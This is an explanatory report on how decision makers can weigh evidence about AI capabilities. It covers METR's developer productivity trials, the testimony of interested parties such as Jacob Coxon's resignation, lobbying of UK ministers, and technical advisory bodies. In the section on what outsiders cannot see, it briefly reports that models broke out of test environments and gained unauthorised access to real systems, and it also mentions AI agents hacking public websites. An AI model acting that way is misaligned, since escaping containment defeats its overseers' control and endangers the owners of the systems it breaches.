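The developers expected to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed they had saved 20%, but they had taken 19% longer. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been slight, but a 20% saving is well outside that range. The outside experts were further off than the developers, even though the experts had read a detailed description of the study and could earn money for an accurate forecast.

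The developers were fairly good at estimating how long a task would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with AI and without. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is harder to learn from experience because hardly anyone does the same task with and without AI.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complex. The tools were also unreliable and lacked knowledge the developers had never written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. With AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. Some found the work less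 tiring, which could be why it felt faster, but the evidence on that is unclear.

The paper warns against assuming the slowdown applies in other settings. The sixteen experts knew their code thoroughly, so they had less to gain from AI than a newcomer would, and the models have improved a lot since.

### METR's later findings

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, the original developers now took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

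METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, perhaps partly because the pay had fallen to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken. Based on its conversations with participants, METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say by how much.

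In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) re-analysed the data and estimated that AI sped up developers' work by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. People may therefore have some idea of where AI helps most, even if they misjudge how much it helps.

In spring 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI makes some low-priority tasks quick enough to be worth doing. For instance, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, though the project had little need for one.

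Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

The median respondent put the gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's first trial measured a slowdown at about that time. The respondents could still be right, because the trial studied different people and measured time, not value. The survey respondents may lean towards enthusiasts, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

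### What this means for executives

An executive who asks whether AI is worth the money will often get an estimate based on employees' own reports. Suppose 200 employees each report saving three hours a week. That makes 600 hours, or 15 full-time jobs, and a finance director may be tempted to cut them. If the employees are as far off as METR's first group of developers, AI is saving no time, and cutting those jobs would leave the firm 15 people short. But an executive who read in 2025 that AI had slowed those developers down, and still keeps it away from programmers in late 2026, is relying on a result about models that almost nobody uses any more.

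METR's trials covered only software. The gap between perceived and actual time savings could be smaller in routine office work, where people know how long a task takes because they have done it hundreds of times, or larger where nobody keeps track of time. METR suggests that future surveys ask managers, who may give more grounded answers because they are closer to decisions about spending on AI. This is plausible but untested, and distance from the work did not help the economists and machine-learning experts in the first trial.

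### What a trial needs before its result can be trusted

A workplace trial has to be designed around the decision it will inform. CRS tested whether a model could write a publishable summary on its own. To find out whether AI would shrink the backlog, CRS could have let analysts use AI on a random half of the bills and compared how many good summaries they finished per week with and without it.

A useful report of a trial gives the exact model, the type of subscription, the instructions and the date. The model should be one of the best the organisation could buy, since a free version's failure is weak evidence about the paid one. If the organisation keeps the tasks and the marking scheme, it can repeat the test in a few days when a better model comes out. Wilson recommends comparing at least two products and putting the non-technical staff who do the work in charge. Those staff also need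 time to learn the tools. Becker and colleagues trained their developers and saw no clear improvement in results over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, so lack of practice probably does not explain the slowdown.

The tasks in a workplace trial should be a fair sample of ordinary work, including difficult cases, and the list should be final before tasks are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Graders should mark all the work to the same standard, without knowing which pieces were done with AI, and record how much correction each piece needs. Time spent checking and correcting the AI's work should count as part of the task.

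Small trials can rule out very little. If a system handles 50 randomly chosen cases without a serious error, its true error rate could still be almost 6%, because a system with that rate would get through 50 cases without one about one time in twenty (0.94<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.05). Time savings are even harder to measure precisely. METR's confidence interval was 37 percentage points wide with 246 tasks, so a department that times 30 documents is unlikely to detect a 10% saving.

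Trials also get harder to run once people depend on the tool, as METR found. An organisation can avoid much of this problem by giving a new tool to randomly chosen teams first, while the others work as before. It can also ask everyone to record how much time they expect to save and, afterwards, how much they think they saved. Comparing those answers with the measured times shows managers how far to trust their staff's estimates when there are no measurements.

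## What AI companies, their staff and campaigners tell lawmakers

A workplace trial can only test models already on sale. Lawmakers depend mostly on AI companies to learn about models still in development and how fast they are improving. Staff at these companies know more about frontier models than anyone else, but they also gain or lose money depending on what outsiders believe. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

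Even when lawmakers know that a speaker has an interest, they can't always tell which way it biases what the speaker says. An AI company has reason to exaggerate what its models can do, so that investors expect them to transform the economy, and to play down the risks, so that regulators don't consider them too dangerous to release. But a large company can also gain from warning about danger, because the warning makes its product sound powerful and strict rules can be harder on smaller competitors. Campaigners may have no product to sell, but they want lawmakers to reach a particular conclusion.

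### How much a statement should change a belief

Lawmakers can use the likelihood ratio to weigh an interested party's testimony, as they can with a vendor's demonstration. Suppose a lawmaker gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. Testimony that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false should raise the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. If the speaker would have said the same thing whether or not the claim was true, the ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 10%, however well informed the speaker is.

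The ratio may not be far above 1 for forecasts by lab leaders, who tend to expect faster progress than other experts do. Suppose the head of an AI company predicts that AI will do most office work within three years. They might say this 90% of the time if it were going to happen and 75% of the time if it were not, because bold forecasts also attract investors. The ratio is then 1.2, and a lawmaker who had put the probability at 10% should raise it only to 12%. It would be more informative if the same person declined to make the prediction, because the ratio would then be 10 to 25, or 0.4, and the lawmaker's estimate should fall from 10% to about 4%. These percentages are invented, and a lawmaker who thinks lab leaders are more candid than this would choose others.

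A warning deserves more weight when the speaker sacrifices something to give it, because fewer people would then give it without believing it. But the sacrifice is only evidence that the speaker is sincere, and sincere people can be wrong. Suppose an AI researcher has a 60% chance of believing in a particular danger if it is real and a 30% chance if it is not. If giving a warning requires no sacrifice and brings attention, all the researchers who believe in the danger might warn about it, along with perhaps half of those who don't. The chance that a researcher gives a warning is then 80% if the danger is real and 65% if it is not, so a lawmaker who thought the danger 10% likely should raise that estimate to 12% after hearing one. If the sacrifice is so large that only believers give warnings, the estimate should rise to 18%, which is the most that any sacrifice could justify in this example.

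### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In seven posts, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. He also claimed that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could kill everyone by 2030. Fortune reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported 169 million views five days later.

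Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure the researchers are under, rather than fake. In Coxon's account, the researchers see the hazards but carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone.

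*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up his equity when he resigned. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and the equity would have vested two months later, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026).

Several people still at Anthropic then publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks wrote that human extinction could happen in the next few years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo, and published a plan to keep building.

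Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his posts were a "marketing stunt", and the equity he gave up is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up less by replying. But he also wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to solve it. A company about to sell shares would be unlikely to advertise that. This admission is therefore more informative to a lawmaker than his remark that AI could kill everyone, which a sceptic can read as praise for the product.

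The evidence for the claims in Coxon's posts is uneven. It is strong for the claim that some people building AI sincerely fear it, because named employees have said that they do. It would take a survey to find out how many of their colleagues agree. The evidence is much weaker for the claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Researchers who work on pretraining see how much each new model improves, but that doesn't specially prepare them to estimate the chance of extinction. Hubinger's figure was also a personal estimate.

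Lawmakers could also easily count the same evidence several times. If Coxon, Hubinger and Marks were independent witnesses and each statement had a likelihood ratio of 2, together they would raise a belief from 10% to 47%. But all three had worked at one company and presumably knew many of the same things. If they knew exactly the same things, hearing all three should raise the belief only to about 18%, the same as hearing one. Anthropic has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading companies, so people who already feared AI may have been more likely to apply. Colleagues who thought Coxon was wrong also had less reason to post.

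### How lawmakers reacted

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill requiring developers to build in a "kill switch" that a person could use. Lieu's Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, was more cautious and called for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

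Sanders's and Lieu's statements are poor evidence that the warning changed anyone's beliefs. Sanders had already called for AI regulation, and Lieu's bill already existed. Coxon's posts may mainly have given them a chance to press for something they already wanted. Nobody asked members of Congress for a probability both before and after September 8.

The top Democrat on one House or Senate committee rejected the warning. Speaking anonymously to Solender, the lawmaker said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who came with extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility.

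A lawmaker can reasonably trust a visitor less because of what the visitor claims. Suppose the lawmaker thinks four in five visitors are careful and the fifth is an alarmist. If careful visitors make an extreme prediction 5% of the time and alarmists 60%, then a visitor who makes one has only a 25% chance of being careful. But the 5% figure is reasonable only if the danger is probably not real. If it were real, careful people would warn of it much more often. A lawmaker who distrusts everyone who gives such a warning could never learn of a real danger from testimony. The lawmaker would do better to judge visitors on other things, such as how their earlier forecasts turned out, what they had access to and what they gave up or risked by giving the warning.

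The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would be "a waste" for the lawmaker's own staff to study the subject in depth when the committee could do it. Members who plan to rely on colleagues in this way have even more reason to care where those colleagues get their information.

A week after Coxon's posts, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, gave a different reason for acting. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they asked for a vote on their bill for federal testing of AI systems. They wrote that recent cases of AI agents hacking into public websites and systems had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. An incident is usually better evidence of a present capability than a forecast is, because investigators can check what happened, but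 it provides little evidence about the risk of extinction.

President Trump was suspicious of the industry's warnings because they came with a request for costly rules, which others might see as a sign of sincerity. In a post on September 14, he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against burdensome rules, and the House was not expected to act before the November election.

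### What outsiders cannot see

Lawmakers often learn about serious AI incidents only because a company announces them. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The disclosures are credible partly because neither company had an obvious reason to invent something so embarrassing. But 51 House Democrats still had to write to the companies to ask how it had happened (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, subpoenaed both companies for information about safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

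METR's November assessment of Anthropic, done with the company's permission, took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

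METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It based this partly on an index that combines benchmark results into one score. Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, but called this judgment very uncertain.

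Those are the figures METR could publish after Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR explains that Anthropic could redact anything not already public, but that METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

Some of the unpublished evidence apparently pointed to faster progress than the public evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the released models, one could argue that Mythos was a single big jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. Results from unreleased models made that hard to maintain. A lawmaker who dismissed all company talk of acceleration as hype would therefore probably have been too sceptical. But access to the redacted evidence would not have settled everything. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its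 own researchers and Anthropic's were still very uncertain.

A company can also leave a misleading impression by making a public statement more definite than its private one. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but it considered a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

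The public wording may have been accurate, but a lawmaker could easily have taken it to mean that the company was safely below 2. METR agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

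METR has its own interests, since it can do this kind of work only if companies give it access. Its record suggests that it is still willing to criticize them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought Anthropic's survey of how staff used its model was weak evidence, partly because the sample was too small and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic still gave METR extensive access a few months later. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so METR does not seem to have set out to confirm the November finding.

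METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which a congressional committee could use as a list of what to ask for. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should read the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it. Members would then need advisers who could interpret what they received. METR already gives lawmakers some of this help. In September, its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the Senate on incidents involving AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*.

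### Company access to ministers

Companies also speak to governments in private. The most detailed count for the UK is by lgonza and a co-author, who have a stake in the subject and compiled it while evaluating ControlAI, a campaign group that works to prevent superintelligence. They used official records of ministers' meetings and the register of consultant lobbyists, from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025.

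| Ministerial meetings about AI in the UK | Number |
|---|---|
| AI industry and its supporters, all departments | At least 530 |
| AI industry and its supporters, Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 314 |
| Google and Google DeepMind, same department | 37 |
| All organisations outside the industry, same department | 28 |
| ControlAI, all departments | About 1 |

Google and its AI laboratory had more meetings at the lead department than everyone outside the industry combined. The evaluators put the overall ratio there at 8.7 to 1. Their counts of 314 and 28 give about 11 to 1, so they presumably defined the categories differently for the two calculations.

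These records give a rough idea of access but leave out much of the contact, including informal conversations and meetings with ordinary members of parliament or ministers' special advisers. The register lists 12 AI organisations that hire outside lobbying firms, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each use three. It does not cover the companies' own lobbying staff, and the evaluators' comparison does not show how much money goes into persuading ministers.

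Frequent meetings also don't show that ministers believe what they hear. A technology minister has good reasons to meet technology companies, and some of the meetings may have been about investment or data centres, with little said about what models can do. The imbalance matters most when a minister has no other source. If nearly every visitor has an interest in the same conclusion, hearing it often is weak evidence that it is true.

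### ControlAI's briefings of UK parliamentarians

ControlAI concentrates on members of parliament who are not ministers. It began in December 2024 with no contacts in parliament and about three staff working on UK lawmakers. They approached members, briefed them one at a time on the risk of extinction from AI, and asked them to sign a statement. By May 5, 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 politicians had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

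ControlAI reports that it persuades about 48.5% of the politicians it meets who did not already support its campaign. Dividing the campaign's 125 signatures by ControlAI's 160 meetings gives a higher figure, 78%, because the 125 include politicians who signed without a meeting or supported the campaign before one. If all 160 meetings had been with different politicians who had not yet signed, a 48.5% success rate would account for about 78 signatures and leave 47 from other routes. The evaluators credit only 5 to 10 signatures to emails from ControlAI's supporters. Politicians who accept a meeting with an unfamiliar group are probably more open to its message than those who ignore the invitation, so the rate would probably be lower if ControlAI could brief every member.

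The evaluators disclose a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also commented on a draft and supplied much of the data. The evaluators conclude that more money for ControlAI's work with lawmakers would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Anyone can check who has publicly signed the statement, but the number of meetings and the conversion rate come from ControlAI's own records.

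The evaluators rank ControlAI's campaign among the fastest they found in recent British politics, though the ranking depends partly on how supporters are counted. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained the support of 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. ControlAI gained 93 supporters at Westminster in sixteen months, or about 70 a year. But only about 46 of them were MPs, while the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in a year. The People's Pledge had well-connected leaders and a popular cause, so ControlAI's result is still impressive for a small group with an unfamiliar message.

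None of this measures what the signatories believe about AI. The evaluators describe the statement as recognising the risk of extinction, but its text is more cautious. It begins by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing that risk to be a global priority. A member can accept that they said this without sharing their view. The statement then praises specialised AI in science and medicine, says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

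Members can sign ControlAI's statement without saying when superintelligence might arrive or what current models can do, so the same signature could come from someone who gives superintelligence a 2% chance of arriving by 2040 or a 60% chance. Some members may sign because they favour regulating technology companies, or because a colleague asked. Others may share ControlAI's fears but refuse because their party opposes the policy. To learn whether briefings change beliefs, ControlAI could randomly choose which willing members to brief first, then ask all the willing members for a few probability estimates before briefing the rest.

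### Campaigns as a source of information

The argument for listening to campaigners is strongest where companies dominate the conversation. ControlAI had about one documented meeting with a minister, compared with at least 530 for the industry. Without campaigners, many members might never hear about a risk that some of the companies' own researchers take very seriously. A private briefing also lets a member ask basic questions without embarrassment. Members can check much of what ControlAI tells them, including which scientists have signed which warnings. Its campaign has also led to two debates in the House of Lords, where members who disagree can answer.

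ControlAI has also briefed lawmakers in other countries. According to lgonza, it briefed 18 members of the US Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers over a similar period. Such a briefing may be one of the few conversations that an office with little technical expertise has about where AI is heading.

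A campaign succeeds when people sign, whether or not its briefing made their beliefs more accurate. ControlAI would probably make much the same case if the real chance of superintelligence this decade were 5% or 50%, so its worry alone should hardly change anyone's estimate of that chance. The specific evidence it presents can change an estimate, if lawmakers allow for what it may have left out. A campaigner trying to stop superintelligence has little reason to dwell on tasks the best models still fail at, just as a company selling a model has little reason to bring up its worst mistakes.

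Campaigns can also make one source look like several. ControlAI's statement relies partly on the authority of company heads, who are interested parties. Its UK supporters have sent more than 10,000 emails using tools it provides. A member might hear a warning from a lab leader, then from ControlAI, worried constituents and a colleague who has signed the statement. The member might then think that four sources agree, even if the last three are only repeating the lab leader.

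Members can get more out of these meetings by asking campaigners and companies the same questions: what they would expect to see in the next year if they were wrong, which named test a model will pass by then, and how likely that is. An answer such as "70% by next December" is easy to give, and the member can check it after a year. After checking several such answers, the member will have some idea of whom to believe.

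## Independent technical advice and whether it changes beliefs

Decision makers can also get advice from people who neither sell models nor run campaigns. Governments pay for much of this advice. Its value depends on who chooses the question, whether the adviser can use the models, and how long the answer takes.

| Source of advice | Who sets the question | Access to models | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
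| Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a US congressional agency that closed in 1995 | Committee chairs, its board or its director | The law barred it from running test facilities | 18 months or more for some reports |
| Technology team of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress | Mostly Congress, but often the team itself for long reports | Products that anyone can buy | From 24 hours for a consultation to three months for a two-page summary, and longer for a full report |
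| Technical fellows in congressional offices | The member or senior aides | Whatever the office may use | Hours or days |
| Parliamentary evidence sessions | The committee | Only through witnesses | Months for a full inquiry |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute and the government | Models that companies share, some before release | Days or weeks of testing |

### The Office of Technology Assessment

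Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, after years of complaints that it had no scientific advice of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Senator Edward Bartlett objected in 1963 that committees too often relied on "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money if Congress approved it. Members of Congress who learn about AI mainly from its developers are in a similar position.

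In 23 years, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. They set out options without recommending one. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the work. The office's budget reached $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, or about $45 million in today's money.

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995 as part of a drive to shrink the government. Representative Ron Packard argued for closing it, admitting that OTA "has done a good job" but saying that other agencies could do the same work. Critics also thought OTA was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said its reports too often came well after the decision. An 18-month wait would be much worse for a question about what AI can do now, because the answer can change within months.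 A slow report could still be useful on questions whose answers change less quickly, such as who should be liable for an AI system's mistakes.

Some Republicans considered OTA biased, mainly because of its work on President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the programme. Representative Rush Holt later replied that OTA could see the technology would not work as claimed, "so they said so". OTA's board had equal numbers from each party, but this did not protect it from accusations of bias. Public advisers who judge whether an AI system can do what its supporters promise should expect similar accusations.

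Congress never repealed the law that created OTA. It lets OTA's board subpoena documents by majority vote but forbids OTA from running laboratories or test facilities. If Congress revived OTA under the same law, the board could in principle demand a company's internal test results, but OTA might have to hire someone else to test a model.

Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, describes the latest attempt to revive the office, a bill introduced in late October. The new Congressional Office of Technology could borrow scientists and engineers from universities and industry for up to a year, and would have to answer questions within two weeks. The deadline addresses the complaint about slowness, but METR can need two weeks to test one model, so the office would mostly be limited to summarising other people's tests.

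The bill specifies no funding. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, the most recent request for a revived OTA was $6 million, but Zach Graves, who has argued for bringing it back, thinks an equivalent would now need nearly $100 million a year. Funding alone may not sustain a new office. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) stresses that it will last only if members of Congress bring it their questions.

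### GAO and the fellows

GAO has taken over part of OTA's work. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that its technology team grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025. Over that period, the team published 32 long assessments, including two on generative AI in 2024, and 53 two-page summaries. It also helps with draft laws, and once advised a committee's staff for six months on several important AI bills, sometimes replying within a day. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

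GAO gives requests from Congress priority over most of its own ideas, so what members learn depends on what they ask. In February 2026, two Republicans on the House science committee asked it to review the federal and state laws that apply to AI (Babin and Obernolte, 2026). They will learn little from that review about what models can do. An assessment that GAO began in May is closer to that subject because it examines, among other things, how AI has changed what cyberattackers can do (GAO's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*).

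GAO could also test AI products itself. In 2023, it bought 12 prenatal supplements, sent them to a laboratory and found that 11 did not fully match their labels. The job took less than nine months. GAO could check a vendor's claims about an AI product in much the same way, probably faster. To test a model that is not yet on sale, it would need the developer's cooperation.

Fellows can answer questions sooner because they work in the office that needs the answers. The Horizon Fellowship places technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places them with members of Congress. The first job is often to work out what to ask. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which trains congressional staff, says aides come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI".

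A fellow can turn that into an answerable question, but usually can't see unreleased models or a company's internal data. Private donors and technology companies pay for some of these fellowships, and critics say that too many have links to the industry. Kosar thinks the fellowships do good on the whole, but asks why Congress doesn't hire such people itself.

### Evidence sessions and the AI Security Institute

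In the UK, a parliamentary committee chooses a subject, asks for written evidence and then questions witnesses in public. Developers, academics and campaigners may appear, so members can ask one witness to respond to another's claims. This is a clear case of Goldman's novice/expert problem, because the committee has no test results of its own to settle a disagreement.

Independent technical advice also takes time. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee began an inquiry into large language models in July 2023 and reported in February 2024. In between, OpenAI and Google both released new leading models. A permanent technology office can help a parliament respond faster. Germany's office published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT appeared, according to Transformer.

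The UK AI Security Institute is the only one of these advisers that can test frontier models itself. Its researchers check for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and companies have let them test some models before release. The government exempted the institute from the usual civil service pay limits so that it could attract specialists. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the ministers who meet the AI industry most often also have test results that do not depend on what the industry tells them.

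But the institute has relied on voluntary agreements for early access, so a company can influence which version the institute sees and for how long. The institute also concentrates on danger, so a minister who wants to know whether a model could handle benefit claims would need a different test. No published study appears to show whether receiving the institute's results helps ministers estimate AI capabilities more accurately.

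### The experiment with German tax advisers

Even good advice may not change anyone's mind. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) ran the most detailed experiment on this question, reported in *Beliefs about Bots*. They surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025, inviting everyone on the official register, and analysed 1,736 responses after removing retired people and implausible answers. Three-quarters of the respondents were self-employed and the median firm had nine employees, so many respondents presumably decide on staff and software themselves.

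Respondents first estimated what percentage of the core tasks in each of four tax occupations could already be automated. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups. The control group saw only its own estimates again. The second group also saw official figures for the two less qualified occupations, the third saw those for the two more qualified ones, and the fourth saw all four. Everyone then entered a new estimate for each occupation on a new screen and could not go back to the old one.

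| Occupation | Official figure | Respondents whose first estimate was lower | Average increase after seeing all four figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

The control group's estimates hardly changed. People who saw figures for only two occupations also raised their estimates for the other two, so they seem to have drawn a general lesson about tax work.

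Brüll and colleagues then estimated how a change in belief of this size affected firms' plans. Expected profit growth rose by 2.6 percentage points and expected revenue growth by 1.6, while expected wage growth rose by only 0.3. The share of firms planning further staff training rose by about 5 points from 76%, and the share planning to adopt AI tools rose by 9.4 points from 71%.

Plans to hire or dismiss staff did not change detectably. The researchers also checked job advertisements over the following months and found no clear effect. Their claim that this rules out even moderate effects is too strong. Only 1.3% of firms in the control group advertised a job, and the confidence interval allows an increase of up to 0.5 percentage points, more than a third of that rate.

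An employer could accept the official figures, change their mind about what software can do, and still have good reasons to keep hiring. In 2023, there were more than three vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk. Some respondents said that clients want to deal with a person. Because a government schedule sets many of the fees, firms that work faster earn more mainly by taking on more clients, and they may still need their clerks to serve them.

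### Are the official figures true?

Brüll and colleagues conclude that firms systematically underestimate how much of their work machines could do. That follows only if the official figures are right. The figures come from the Job-Futuromat, a tool from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. Experts break each occupation into core tasks and judge whether a computer or computer-controlled machine could do each one fully automatically with current technology. The score is then

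automatability = automatable core tasks ÷ all core tasks × 100

The official figure counts every task equally, however long it takes. If a computer could do four of a job's five core tasks, the figure would be 80%, even if those four took up only 40% of the week. An employer who thinks in hours might say 40%, and both figures would be correct.

Another problem with the figure for tax clerks is that nobody can give an estimate above 100%, so the only possible mistake is to go too low. An employer who said 95% counts as having underestimated. The 99.3% in the table means only that hardly anyone answered 100%.

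The scores are also a poor guide to frontier models. Brüll and colleagues defend the 100% score partly by noting that ordinary accounting software already supported bookkeeping, payroll and VAT filing before generative AI. They add that the scores describe what is technically feasible, not what firms have automated. But a program that supports a task may still need someone to deal with missing receipts and unusual cases. To find out whether a system could do a clerk's job, someone would have to give it a clerk's work and grade the results, as Epoch AI did with its own routine tasks.

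The figures are still useful evidence. They come from specialists with no software to sell, and their ranking of the four occupations matches the respondents'. An employer who had never thought about the question could reasonably give them some weight.

The experiment shows that official information persuaded employers, but it can't show whether their beliefs became more accurate. Suppose an employer raises an estimate for tax clerks from 60% to 73%. The error falls from 40 points to 27 if the true figure is 100%, but rises from 5 points to 8 if the true figure is 65%.

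### The Harvard event

Accuracy is even harder to establish in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which studied an event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares, the speaker, is also one of the study's two authors.

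About 180 people attended the event, and 89 completed surveys both before and after it. In each survey, respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the study reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look larger than it was, because with such wide ranges the median can jump 20 points when a few people in the middle change their answers. Of the 89 respondents, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

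People who knew little about the subject changed their answers most. Of the 15 who had previously heard "a little" about it, nine raised their answer and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their answer and none raised it, but ten people are far too few to show that experts react differently.

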